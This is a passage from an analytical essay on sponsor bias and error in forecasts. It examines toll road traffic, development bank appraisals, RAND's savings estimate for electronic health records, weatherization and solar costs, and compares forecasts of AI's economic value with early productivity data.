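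*Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010) cites an earlier review that found the same pattern, with industry-funded studies more than twice as likely to report a cost below $20,000 per QALY.

### Traffic on toll roads

Toll roads have the outcome data that the medical studies lack, because operators count the vehicles. Between 2002 and 2005 the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's collected forecasts for 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau, reports that first-year traffic averaged 77% of the forecast, a forecast ratio (forecast divided by outcome) of about 1.3.

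The errors also varied a lot. In *Travel Demand Forecasts*, Bain (2016) fitted a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.26 to the 104 results. On that curve, only about one road in five reached its forecast. Correcting every forecast for the average shortfall would still leave typical errors of around a third.

Critics told Bain, who worked on the agency's studies, that first-year traffic was the wrong test because drivers take time to discover a road. He and his colleagues then followed 25 roads for five years, and the average ratio of actual to forecast traffic rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. Traffic did move closer to the forecasts in smaller samples from Spain and Australia.

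Comparing toll roads with toll-free roads helps to separate bias from random error. In Standard & Poor's 2004 comparison, the ratio of actual to forecast traffic averaged 0.76 on toll roads and 0.96 on toll-free roads, but the spread was about the same. The toll-free data came from Bent Flyvbjerg, an academic who studies large projects, whose own average was 1.09. Traffic is therefore about equally hard to predict on both kinds of road, but only the toll-road forecasts were clearly too high on average.

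Toll road promoters need to attract investors, which gives them a reason to forecast high traffic. But forecasters also have to guess how much drivers will pay to save time. Actual traffic averaged 81% of the forecast in countries used to tolls and 58% elsewhere, so unfamiliarity with tolls probably explains part of the gap.

### Banks and other sponsors

The agency's first study grouped forecasts for 32 roads by who had commissioned them. *Understanding and Accommodating Risk and Uncertainty in Toll Road Projects* (Lemp and Kockelman, 2009) gives the results for roads the agency rated as low, average or high risk. The figures are actual traffic as a share of forecast traffic.

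| Risk | First year, bank forecasts | First year, other forecasts | Years to settle | Once settled, bank forecasts | Once settled, other forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| High | 0.7 | 0.45 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A bank that lends to a toll road loses money if traffic falls short of expectations and gains little if traffic exceeds them, so it has reason to want a cautious forecast. The banks' forecasts were more accurate than the others in every risk group, and the difference grew with the risk, but they were still too high in the first year.

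The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. The "other" forecasts came from public agencies, interest groups and companies bidding for the road, so the table doesn't isolate bidders. The 32 roads are split into six groups, which leaves only about five roads per group, and the agency never published the formula for its risk rating.

### Why the highest forecast wins

Governments usually award a toll road to the bidder that asks for the lowest toll, the smallest subsidy or the shortest contract, or that offers the largest payment up front. A bidder that expects more traffic can afford a better offer on any of these. According to Oxera's *Disincentivising overbidding for toll road concessions* (2012), a consultancy report for the Australian government, the forecast mattered even more in Australia, where officials had fixed the design and the tolls in advance, so bidders competed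 mainly on their traffic and revenue forecasts.

Suppose five honest bidders forecast 35,000, 45,000, 50,000, 55,000 and 65,000 cars a day for a road that will carry 50,000. Their average forecast is right, but the bidder expecting 65,000 makes the best offer and wins, so the winning forecast is 30 percent too high. This is the winner's curse, and an experienced bidder will lower its estimate to allow for it. The more rivals it has, the more it should lower the estimate, because beating ten rivals is a stronger sign of having been too optimistic than beating two.

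Athias and Nuñez (2008), in *The more the merrier?*, tested whether bidders allow for the winner's curse, using forecasts and actual traffic from 49 toll road contracts. Winning forecasts were less inflated when there were more bidders, so bidders apparently allowed for it. The effect was stronger when the government hadn't published a traffic forecast. It was weaker in countries where companies could easily renegotiate their contracts, because a bidder that expects to renegotiate risks less by winning with a forecast that is too high.

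Some bidders inflate their forecasts on purpose, even though they will own part of the road. According to PPIAF (2016), a World Bank fund that advises governments on private infrastructure, they can make more from building the road than they lose on their share of it, and lenders or the government may bear much of the loss. The traffic consultants often have a financial interest in high forecasts too. Bain lists 17 reasons for Australia's failed toll roads, including consultants on large success fees and traffic models with "all the dials turned up to 11".

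The Australian results were unusually bad. BITRE cites a study of five roads whose first-year traffic was 45 percent below forecast on average. The operator of Brisbane's CLEM7 tunnel went into receivership in 2011 owing banks A$1.3 billion, and the receivers sued the tunnel's traffic forecasters for A$1.7 billion. Sydney's Cross City Tunnel failed financially twice.

Bain also notes that the losing bidders' forecasts were bunched at around half the winner's. If actual traffic was a little over half of what the winners predicted, the losers were roughly right. The comparison is loose, because Bain's figure is in dollars and the traffic figure is in cars, but it suggests the bidders with the worst forecasts won the auctions even though some of the other forecasts were good.

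Oxera thinks that a scheme like the one used by Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, could discourage exaggerated forecasts for toll roads. Water companies can charge higher prices if they forecast higher investment costs, so they have an incentive to exaggerate. Ofwat therefore rewards a company whose spending is close to its forecast, and sets the reward above anything the company could gain by overstating its costs.

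### Optimism or deceit

Governments that build railways and free roads have to win approval and funding, though not an auction. Flyvbjerg has collected the most widely cited record of how their forecasts turned out. In averages he and a co-author published in 2021, rail projects cost 40 percent more than forecast and carried 34 percent less traffic. Roads cost 24 percent more and carried 4 percent less.

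If traffic is a fair measure of benefits, the average railway delivered less than half the forecast benefit per dollar (0.66 divided by 1.40 is 0.47), and the average road delivered about 77 percent. Flyvbjerg and his co-author wrote that forecasters typically overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 percent. The rail averages imply an overestimate of about 110 percent, within that range, but the road averages imply about 30 percent, below it.

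In a 2002 paper on cost overruns, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues concluded that promoters were lying. They argued that honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and that forecasters should learn from them, but overruns had continued for decades. BITRE reports that Flyvbjerg also found no improvement in road traffic forecasts over 30 years.

Honest error could also explain the same record. PPIAF notes that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how similar ones turned out, and that evidence about the distant future is too thin to correct them. Forecasters also can't learn much from mistakes that nobody measures. The project managers whom Flyvbjerg interviewed blamed out-of-date data and wrong assumptions about where people would build homes and offices, although a manager who had deliberately skewed a forecast would be unlikely to admit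 it.

Selection could also produce errors in one direction without any optimism or deceit. Governments build the projects with favorable forecasts, so a project whose benefits are underestimated by chance may never be built, while one whose benefits are overestimated gets built and falls short of its forecast. Athias and Nuñez call this the survivor's curse. It doesn't fade with experience, because governments keep selecting projects the same way, and it should be strongest where forecasts are least certain. They conclude that nobody can infer forecasters' motives from the distribution of errors alone.

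Correcting a forecast may not work if the forecaster skewed it to win approval, because they can respond by skewing it more. A forecaster who is only optimistic will accept the correction.

### When the lender does the appraisal

Another way to investigate the cause is to examine forecasts that a project's promoter doesn't control. When a development bank lends to a government for infrastructure, the borrowing country proposes and builds the project, but the bank appraises it. After completion, the bank must publish a new estimate of the project's value. A separate unit reviews that estimate and grades the project, and the grades affect later loan applications.

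Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks’ Infrastructure Appraisals*, collected completion reports from 2000 to 2024 for 574 transport projects financed by the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. He compared each project's economic rate of return at appraisal with the bank's estimate after completion. The economic rate of return is the yearly return to society on the money spent, similar to an interest rate. A project is usually worth building if its return exceeds a minimum, most often 12 percent at these banks.

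| Projects | Average forecast return | Average return after completion | Projects below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, roads | 35.6% | 37.6% | 2% |
| Asian Development Bank, roads | 20.0% | 21.2% | 1% |
| Inter-American Development Bank, roads | 25.5% | 23.8% | 6% |
| World Bank, other transport | 29.9% | 29.0% | 8% |
| Asian Development Bank, other transport | 21.4% | 20.6% | 16% |

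None of the five differences between forecast and later return is statistically significant. Construction still cost about 11 percent more than planned and finished around two years late, but slightly higher traffic than forecast partly offset this. Parra López also calculated that if the banks' railways, ports and airports had missed their forecasts by as much as the railways in Flyvbjerg's data, 41 percent of those at the World Bank and 60 percent of those at the Asian Development Bank would have fallen below the minimum return.

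He also looked for signs that appraisers had inflated the forecasts for weak projects to get them approved. If they had, projects with forecast returns just above the minimum should have fallen furthest short. Instead, those projects usually beat their forecasts, and the ones with the highest forecast returns tended to fall short, as random error alone would cause them to do.

Parra López concludes that the banks' rules explain their accuracy, and that bias elsewhere comes mainly from promoters who deliberately skew their forecasts. His study can't establish either claim. Every project in his sample had both a bank appraisal and a later review, so he can't compare them with projects that lacked these checks, or separate the effects of the two rules. He acknowledges that the causal question is open. Even if the rules did improve accuracy, that wouldn't show that the bias elsewhere was deceit,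 because outside appraisal and compulsory review would also reduce honest optimism.

The banks' projects also differ greatly from those in Flyvbjerg's data. The banks finance little high-speed rail, which is especially prone to overruns, and nearly a quarter of the sample is in China and India, where fast growth may have filled new roads sooner than expected. Parra López cites a small study of Norwegian roads in which the national administration's own appraisals worked fairly well, so roads may be easier to appraise.

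World Bank evaluators found a gap between forecast and later returns for projects in the 1970s and 1980s. The gap narrowed by about 2000, for reasons nobody fully understands. The bank was already calculating returns after completion in those earlier decades, or there would have been no gap to report, so later review can't have been enough on its own to make forecasts accurate.

The returns after completion are also partly forecasts, because the banks estimate them about a year after construction ends, when most of a road's traffic is still in the future. The changes in estimated return had almost no correlation with cost overruns or delays, although a project that costs more than planned should usually return less. Parra López suggests several reasons, including errors in the reports and benefits that traffic counts don't capture. Whatever the reason, the lack of correlation weakens the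 claim that the forecasts were accurate, because the measure of accuracy may be unreliable.

### How large the effect is

These samples use different units, but each allows a rough estimate of how much more favourable the interested party's forecast was. In the table below, 1.5 means that the interested party's forecast was 50 percent more favourable to the sponsor than the comparison forecast, after adjusting for the actual outcome where the data allow.

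| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Industry-sponsored medical analyses against others | 1.5 |
| Low-risk toll roads, other sponsors against banks | 1.1 |
| Average-risk toll roads, other sponsors against banks | 1.2 |
| High-risk toll roads, other sponsors against banks | 1.6 |
| Road traffic, Flyvbjerg's data against development banks | 1.1 |
| Rail traffic, Flyvbjerg's data against development banks' non-road projects | 1.6 |
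| Australian toll roads, winning bids against losing bids | About 2 |

Except for the Australian bids, the ratios run from 1.1 to 1.6. These are smaller than the gap in forecasts of what regulations would cost, where industry's figures were roughly twice the regulators', and far smaller than the tenfold errors in the best-known anecdotes. The Australian bidders all had the same interest in a high forecast, so their ratio instead shows how much selecting only the most extreme forecast can add.

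Most of the other ratios probably overstate how much sponsors bias a given forecast, because companies may really have better drugs to study and banks may finance easier projects. Selection still matters to a reader who wants to know whether a road will fill up, because an honest forecast that won an auction is as misleading as a deliberately biased one. Better drugs, by contrast, would justify a favourable forecast.

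The ratios are higher for high-risk toll roads than for low-risk ones, and higher for rail than for roads. Optimism, shading and selection would each produce this pattern, because uncertainty gives the first two more room and strengthens the third. A sponsor's influence is therefore likely to be largest where readers are least able to check it. It is also hard to spot in any single forecast, because errors of around a third remained in the toll-road data even after removing the average bias, and these are as large as most of the sponsorship effects.

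## Predicted benefits of new technology, checked later

Researchers have to estimate what a technology saves after it has spread through an industry, because nobody records the savings the way a toll road's operator counts cars. They often find that the forecaster attached conditions that were never met. Both problems affect an unusually well-documented forecast of savings from electronic health records in the United States.

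### The $81 billion forecast

Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (2005) that electronic records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year, about 5 percent of what Americans then spent on health care. Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson and Johnson, and Xerox sponsored the study. Cerner and General Electric sold record systems, so a forecast of large savings was good for their business.

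*Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs* (Girosi, Meili and Scoville, 2005) describes ten sources of savings, five in hospitals and five in outpatient care. The team began with a survey showing that 20 to 25 percent of hospitals and 15 to 20 percent of doctors' offices had bought health information technology systems by 2004. They assumed that adoption would reach 90 percent after 15 years, based on the pace in other industries. Then they searched published studies for measured effects, such as shorter hospital stays and less paperwork for nurses. Where studies disagreed about the size of a saving, the team ran simulations across the range, generally reported the average, and scaled it up to the whole country.

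They estimated the safety benefits separately. For outpatients, they started with eight million harmful drug reactions a year, of which a third to a half were preventable. Electronic prescribing might avoid two-thirds of the preventable ones, or about two million, each of which would have cost $1,000 to $2,000 to treat.

| Part of the estimate | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Efficiency savings at 90 percent adoption | More than $77 billion |
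| Fewer drug reactions in hospitals | About $1 billion |
| Fewer drug reactions among outpatients | $3.5 billion |
| Average efficiency savings during the 15 years of adoption | $42 billion |
| Average cost of the systems during those years | $7.6 billion |

The first three rows add up to the famous $81 billion. It is a gross saving for a single future year, after nearly everyone has adopted the technology. The paper also gives net savings over the whole 15 years, $371 billion from hospitals and $142 billion from doctors' offices, which works out at about $34 billion a year. (The paper's subtitle gives the savings as "$142-$371 billion", as if these were two ends of a range.)

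Hillestad and colleagues left out of their calculation studies that had found electronic records saved nothing or made things worse, because they thought the likely cause was "ineffective or not-yet-effective implementation". One study had found that computerised ordering increased medication errors, and the team assumed that a carefully redesigned process would avoid this.

### From the journal to the campaign

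In a shorter brief, *Health Information Technology* (2005), the RAND team recommended that the federal government act on the estimate by offering incentives to providers. They also suggested direct subsidies, which they said would greatly speed adoption.

By 2008 Barack Obama's presidential campaign was citing the $77 billion in savings from efficiency alone. That was more than half of the $120 billion a year that Obama promised his health plan would save by the end of his first term, or up to $2,500 a family. For *Obama's Inflated Health 'Savings'*, Henig and Robertson (2008) asked Richard Hillestad, who had led the study, about this claim. He said that the model didn't reach $77 billion until 2019 and that the figure didn't subtract costs. He was also "not real confident" that adoption would reach 90 percent by then, since doctors had to buy the systems while insurers got many of the benefits.

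Hagen and Richmond (2008) criticised RAND's estimate in *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*, published by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. They objected that RAND had estimated the potential effect of electronic records instead of the likely one. Most American doctors charge for each service, so they have a financial reason not to order fewer tests in the office. Hagen and Richmond also thought RAND had clearly biased the result by leaving out unfavourable studies. RAND had also compared its forecast with a future in which adoption stayed at its 2004 level, although more providers would have bought systems anyway.

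Hagen and Richmond also examined RAND's estimates of individual savings. RAND had assumed that a 10 percent shorter hospital stay would cost 10 percent less, but if records shorten a stay mainly by speeding up procedures, some costs just move to an earlier day. The estimate of shorter stays came from three studies. Two covered single hospitals and found reductions of 5 and 30 percent, and the third used data from 1996, when pressure from insurers was already forcing hospitals to cut costs. RAND also assumed that every doctor's office would save on staff who fetched paper files. But about half of doctors worked in small practices, where the same person also booked appointments and sent bills, so the office couldn't easily cut the job.

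RAND replied in a letter that its estimate was probably too low, because it left out benefits such as the use of records in research. It also stressed that the study had passed peer review and had a respected steering group. Peter Orszag, director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), answered in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that the CBO had not criticised any of those things, or the companies' funding. He was concerned about the questions the study was designed to answer and how people had used it in the policy debate.

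In February 2009 Obama signed the HITECH Act, part of an economic stimulus law, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records. The Congressional Budget Office (2009) had forecast that the act would require $30 billion in net payments and reduce national health costs by about 0.3 percent between 2011 and 2019. At 2013 spending levels, that reduction is around $8 billion a year, a tenth of RAND's figure. Part of the difference is that the CBO counted only the adoption the law would add, about 25 percentage points, whereas RAND counted a rise of about 70 points. Scaled up to 70 points, the CBO's estimate is around $24 billion, and RAND's is still more than three times as high.

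The RAND forecast's influence on the law is hard to judge. Lawmakers had a much lower official estimate, and they were looking for ways to spend money in a recession. But a researcher quoted in PBS's *Study Challenges Electronic Health Records Savings* said that much of the discussion before the Act assumed substantial savings. HIMSS, a health technology society, was still citing savings of up to $77 billion when Obama signed the Act, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2009).

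### Nearly everyone adopted, and the savings are hard to find

With the subsidies, RAND's adoption forecast was fairly accurate. The table compares it and the CBO's forecasts with official figures from *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026). Each source defines an electronic record system a little differently.

| | Hospitals | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
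| RAND's assumption for the end of 2018 | 90% | 90% |
| CBO forecast for 2019, without the subsidies | 45% | 65% |
| CBO forecast for 2019, with the subsidies | 70% | 90% |
| Actual, 2018 | 98% | 82% |
| Actual, 2024 | Over 99% | 91% |

Dranove, Forman and Goldfarb found that costs at first rose at hospitals that adopted electronic records. After three years, costs fell at hospitals with access to complementary inputs, the other resources a hospital needs to save money with the technology. At hospitals in unfavourable conditions, costs were still higher after six years. *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs*, a 2021 paper, describes the wider research on cost and quality as mixed but mostly positive. The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* notes that no study had shown a favourable effect across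 the industry.

Electronic records also made it easier to bill for more, an effect the RAND model did not include. Conversable Economist's *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective* (2013) quotes a New York Times analysis finding that hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare, the public insurer for older people, in 2010 than in 2005, at least partly because they had changed their billing codes.

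In January 2013, RAND revisited its forecast in *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* and acknowledged that the promised savings hadn't arrived and that annual national health spending had grown by $800 billion since 2005. The rise in spending is weak evidence that the savings failed to appear, because spending was growing by about $100 billion every year, enough to hide the full $81 billion in savings in less than a year. The review also came six years before the forecast was due.

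### Was the forecast wrong?

Kellermann and Jones (2013), reviewers at RAND, blamed the missing savings on the way Americans had designed and used the technology. In slides on their paper, *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*, they pointed out that the 2005 team had written of "what could happen" if providers adopted connected systems widely, used them effectively and changed how they delivered care. They found that most systems couldn't exchange data, and that only 40 percent of doctors and 27 percent of hospitals had even a basic system. Few doctors liked using them, and insurers still mostly paid for each service. Kellermann and Jones said the savings should follow once the conditions were met.

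The 2005 paper states its conditions plainly, and politicians who left them out deserve much of the blame. But it also says that the estimate wasn't a best case and that reaching it wouldn't require radical changes in health care. It then uses the estimate to argue that the government should act at once, which makes sense only if the savings are reasonably likely. The paper describes the main obstacle, that providers would pay for the systems and lose revenue by using them well, but doesn't estimate the chance that anyone would remove it.

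The conditions also don't justify the treatment of unfavourable studies. If a hospital that saves money counts as evidence for the forecast, and one that doesn't must have used the system badly, then no result could have lowered the estimate. The argument that savings will come when the conditions are met has the same weakness, because any shortfall can be blamed on conditions that haven't been met yet. Clifford Goodman of the Lewin Group, a consultancy, made a simpler and more accurate forecast in the same issue of the journal. According to Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year*, he wrote that none of the potential savings were likely to show up in total national health spending.

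### McKinsey marks its own forecasts

Forecasters seldom review their own forecasts without a public dispute to prompt them. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, has done so twice. McKinsey sells advice on using data, so it has an interest in high estimates of what data can do.

In *Big data* (2011), the institute estimated the value that organisations could create by analysing very large sets of data. In *The age of analytics* (2016), it estimated how much of that value they had captured.

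| Area | Potential, as estimated in 2011 | Share captured by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Location data | Over $100 billion in revenue for service providers and up to $700 billion in value for users | 50 to 60% |
| American retail | Profit margins up by more than 60 percent | 30 to 40% |
| Manufacturing | Product development costs down by up to 50 percent | 20 to 30% |
| European public sector | About €250 billion a year | 10 to 20% |
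| American health care | About $300 billion a year | 10 to 20% |

If these estimates are read as predictions for 2016, they were too high by a factor of about two for location data and five to ten for health care. That reading is a little harsh, since McKinsey had called them potential and some covered periods that had not yet ended. The ranking of the areas is more informative than the exact shares, which rest on McKinsey's own judgement of a quantity that nobody records in their accounts. Phone companies and app makers could build location services into their products, while hospitals and government departments had to reorganise work, share data with one another and overcome incentives that rewarded old ways of working, much as they did with health records.

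The second forecast concerned the internet of things, meaning machines, vehicles and other objects that carry sensors and send data over a network. In 2015 the institute estimated that it could be worth between $3.9 trillion and $11.1 trillion a year by 2025, including value to consumers that is not counted in GDP. In its 2021 review it estimated the value captured in 2020 at $1.6 trillion and cut the range for 2025 to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion. Its range for 2030 was $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion, so it now expected the original high estimate for 2025 to be possible about five years later.

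The two ranges for 2025 overlap between $3.9 trillion and $6.3 trillion. An outcome of $4 trillion would therefore make both forecasts accurate by the test that Harrington and colleagues applied to regulators. But it would be only about a third of the $11 trillion at the top of the first range, which is probably the figure that most people who repeated the forecast in 2015 remembered.

### What the gas meter showed

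Home insulation offers a cleaner test, because energy companies meter what each house uses. Under the federal Weatherization Assistance Program, contractors insulate the homes of low-income families for free. An engineering model predicts how much energy each improvement will save, and officials use the predictions to decide what to install.

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, ran an experiment with about 30,000 households in Michigan. They couldn't ethically or practically forbid some families to apply for home improvements such as insulation, so they encouraged a random group to apply, with home visits, phone calls and help with the forms. About 6 percent of the encouraged households got the improvements, against less than 1 percent of the rest. Because the encouragement was random, any difference in average energy use between the groups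 should come from the additional improved homes. If, for example, the encouraged group used 1 percent less energy and its share of insulated homes was 5 percentage points higher, insulation must have cut energy use in those additional homes by about 20 percent on average.

The improvements cut a household's energy use by roughly 10 to 20 percent. The model had predicted savings more than three times as large, and the work cost about twice what the energy savings were worth. Even with the value of lower emissions included, the investment returned about −7.8 percent a year.

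Fowlie and colleagues measured indoor temperatures and found no significant increase. This is evidence against a popular explanation for such shortfalls, the rebound effect, in which people turn the thermostat up when heating becomes cheaper. The winner's curse may have contributed, because officials choose the improvements with the best predicted return for each house, and the highest predictions are more likely to be overestimates.

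Christensen, Francisco, Myers and colleagues (2023) estimated how much each cause contributed to the gap in *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*. They studied the same federal programme in Illinois, using machine learning to predict how much energy each home would have used without the work. Errors in the engineering model explained up to 41 percent of the gap, mostly because it overestimated the savings from insulating walls. Differences in workmanship explained 43 percent and the rebound effect only 6 percent.

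The health-records dispute lacked this kind of evidence. The workmanship share represents savings that were possible but that ordinary contractors didn't deliver, which resembles RAND's condition that providers use the systems effectively. The share due to the model is a forecasting error that would remain however well the contractors worked. A programme can correct the model with past results, but to recover the savings lost to workmanship it needs better contractors or payment tied to measured savings.

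### Solar power beat the forecasts

Some benefit forecasts are far too low. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models that researchers use to study climate policy. On average, they predicted that costs would fall by 2.6 percent a year, and all predicted a fall of less than 6 percent a year. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year.

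Compounded over ten years, the average projection implies that solar systems would cost 23 percent less in 2020 than in 2010, but they actually cost about 80 percent less. The forecast cost was nearly four times the actual cost, and even a projected decline of 6 percent a year would have given a figure 2.7 times the actual cost.

The climate modellers had no stake in solar power, but their forecasts were less accurate than those of interested parties. In 2011 the US Department of Energy, which was promoting solar, set a target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity from large solar plants by 2020. In 2017 it announced that the industry had met that target three years early, though rooftop systems hadn't yet met theirs. A target isn't quite a forecast, but anyone who had assumed a higher cost because the department was promoting solar would have been less accurate.

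Solar panels are made on production lines, and manufacturers get better at making them as they make more. Buyers of solar electricity also don't have to do anything differently. This probably made the gains easier to realise than those from health records, which required hospitals to change how they worked, or insulation, which required a careful contractor in every house. But solar is only one example, chosen after it had succeeded, and few people remember the technologies with similar promises whose costs stayed high.

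### Where benefit forecasts go wrong

The most common fault is to present a potential benefit as a prediction. A figure that depends on several conditions may be correct and still be a poor guide to what will happen. Suppose RAND's $81 billion in savings required four independent conditions, each with a 70 percent chance of being met. All four would be met only 24 percent of the time, so if the savings were zero otherwise, the expected saving would be about $19 billion. That figure would be higher if some of the savings could arrive without all the conditions, or if the conditions tended to occur together. Even so, an estimate can shrink quickly when it depends on several assumptions, even if each one sounds reasonable.

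Forecasters also tend to assume that people will adopt a technology too quickly, as McKinsey did with the internet of things. Electronic health records only partly fit this pattern, because hospitals adopted them faster than RAND expected and doctors only about five years later than it expected. The useful kind of adoption, with connected systems and changed routines, lagged behind. A forecaster who counts purchases can therefore overestimate the benefit even when the count is right. Crediting a policy with adoption that would have happened without it inflates the estimate further.

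Gross benefit figures can also mislead. The home-insulation programme saved energy, but the savings were worth less than the programme cost, so reporting them alone would have made a losing investment look like a success. RAND published the costs of health records, but people quoted the $81 billion figure without them. One party's gain can also be another's loss, as when software helps a hospital bill Medicare for more.

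Finally, many forecasts give no date or probability, which makes them impossible to score. McKinsey gave a range for 2025 but didn't say whether $4 trillion was more likely than $11 trillion. RAND's model had a clear date, but the headline omitted it, so the Obama campaign could move the savings forward by six years and critics could declare the forecast a failure six years early.

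## Predicted economic benefits of AI, and results so far

Most headline forecasts of AI's economic value are for 2030 or later, so nobody can yet check them against outcomes the way Standard & Poor's checked toll road forecasts. Researchers can still compare them with early evidence, which by late 2026 included national productivity figures, estimates of how much data centre construction had added to GDP, and several trials in which people forecast how much AI would help before anyone measured it.

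### What the headline figures assume

In 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which sells advice on using AI, forecast that the technology would make world GDP 14 percent higher in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion (Chainey, 2017, *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030*). About $6.6 trillion would come from higher productivity and $9 trillion from extra consumer demand, according to the business magazine fDi Intelligence. PwC wrote in an account of its method that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet explored the consumer effect in great detail. More than half of the forecast gain therefore depends on the part with the least earlier research. A better product can also win customers from a rival without raising total spending, in which case GDP would barely change.

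If the gain PwC forecast had built up evenly from 2017, AI would have added about 1 percent to world GDP every year, and more than 9 percent by 2026. PwC can fairly reply that new technology spreads slowly at first, so most of the gain should come late. But then no result before about 2030 could count against the forecast.

PwC has since published another forecast of similar size, *AI could boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025), with a later date of 2035. The firm's less favourable scenarios put the gain at 8 percent or 1 percent, according to The Exchange Asia's *Artificial Intelligence Could Boost Global GDP by Up to 15 Percentage Points*. The two forecasts probably have different starting points, so the later date may not mean a five-year delay. The headline quotes the top of the range, but almost any outcome would fit a range from 1 to 15 percent.

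McKinsey's researchers had found that organisations captured only part of the value McKinsey once forecast for big data. In 2023 they estimated that generative AI could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in corporate profits, a figure they reached by adding up 63 uses of the technology, The National (2023) reported. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* estimates that the technology could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth across the whole economy through 2040. Over 17 years, that would make workers about 2 percent more productive at the low end and about 11 percent at the high end.

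Goldman Sachs, an investment bank with clients on every side of the AI boom, produced the forecast that is easiest to check, although its best-known number is not the part that can be checked. In 2023 the bank estimated that generative AI could raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year over a decade. That would more than double the growth rate, which was 1.3 percent a year in the decade to 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*. In slides from that November, Goldman Sachs (2023) split the effect into the labour that AI replaces, the higher output of workers who keep their jobs, and the new jobs that replaced workers find. The slides assume a ten-year adoption period and include scenarios with more job losses and with much more powerful AI.

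The 1.5-point figure is for a decade of widespread adoption, with no start date. Goldman's economists were much more cautious about particular years. They expected a boost of no more than 0.1 points until 2027, according to The National. Goldman Sachs reported that they expected AI to have a measurable effect on American GDP from 2027, to add 0.4 points to annual growth by 2034, and eventually to automate around 25 percent of work tasks in rich countries.

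| Forecaster | Size | Due | Can anyone score it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | World GDP 14% higher | 2030 | No |
| PwC, 2025 | World GDP 1% to 15% higher | 2035 | No, and the range is very wide |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 0.1 to 0.6 points a year on productivity growth | 2040 | No |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023, headline | 1.5 points a year on American productivity growth | Ten years of wide adoption | No, because the decade has no start date |
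| Goldman Sachs, 2023, dated | At most 0.1 points a year on American growth | Before 2027 | Roughly |
| Public First for Google, 2023 | £400 billion for Britain | 2030 | No |

### An estimate from outside the industry

The economist Daron Acemoglu forecast a far smaller gain in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that about 20 percent of work tasks are exposed to AI, and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of all tasks. He also assumed that AI would cut the cost of the automated tasks by about 14 percent on average. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a gain of roughly 0.66 percent in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the whole decade. Goldman's headline forecast is an extra 1.5 points every year.

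Acemoglu's estimate multiplies several numbers together, so changing any one of them can change the result a lot. The 23 percent share of exposed tasks worth automating came from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings came from early experiments with chatbots. If firms found it worthwhile to automate 70 percent of exposed tasks and saved 25 percent on each, the gain would be 3.5 percent. Acemoglu also left out new products and faster scientific research, the gains AI's promoters talk about most. He has no AI product to sell, but forecasters with nothing to sell can also be far off, as climate modellers were about solar power.

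### Productivity statistics

American productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the full year it rose 2.4 percent.

How much productivity growth has accelerated depends on the baseline. The latest year's 2.4 percent is 0.9 points above the 1.5 percent average from 2007 to 2019, and that gain is more than half of Goldman's headline forecast. But it is only 0.2 points above the 2.2 percent average since 1947. It is also only 0.1 points above the 2.3 percent average since late 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT came out.

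In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that came before generative AI. They find that AI's own effect on national productivity appears small so far, but think large and lasting effects are likely. They also report that consumers and firms are adopting AI rapidly, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

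The statistics are too noisy to test the more cautious forecasts. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the bureau's first estimate of the past year's growth, which the bureau raised by 0.3 points a month later. That revision is three times both the boost Goldman expected before 2027 and the low end of McKinsey's range. The evidence is consistent with Goldman's forecast for the years before 2027, but also with no effect.

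### Building data centres

AI's clearest effect on the economy so far is company spending on data centres. Fortune (2025) reported the economist Jason Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. Promoters of AI can quote that figure correctly, but Furman warned that the economy would probably still have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have expanded.

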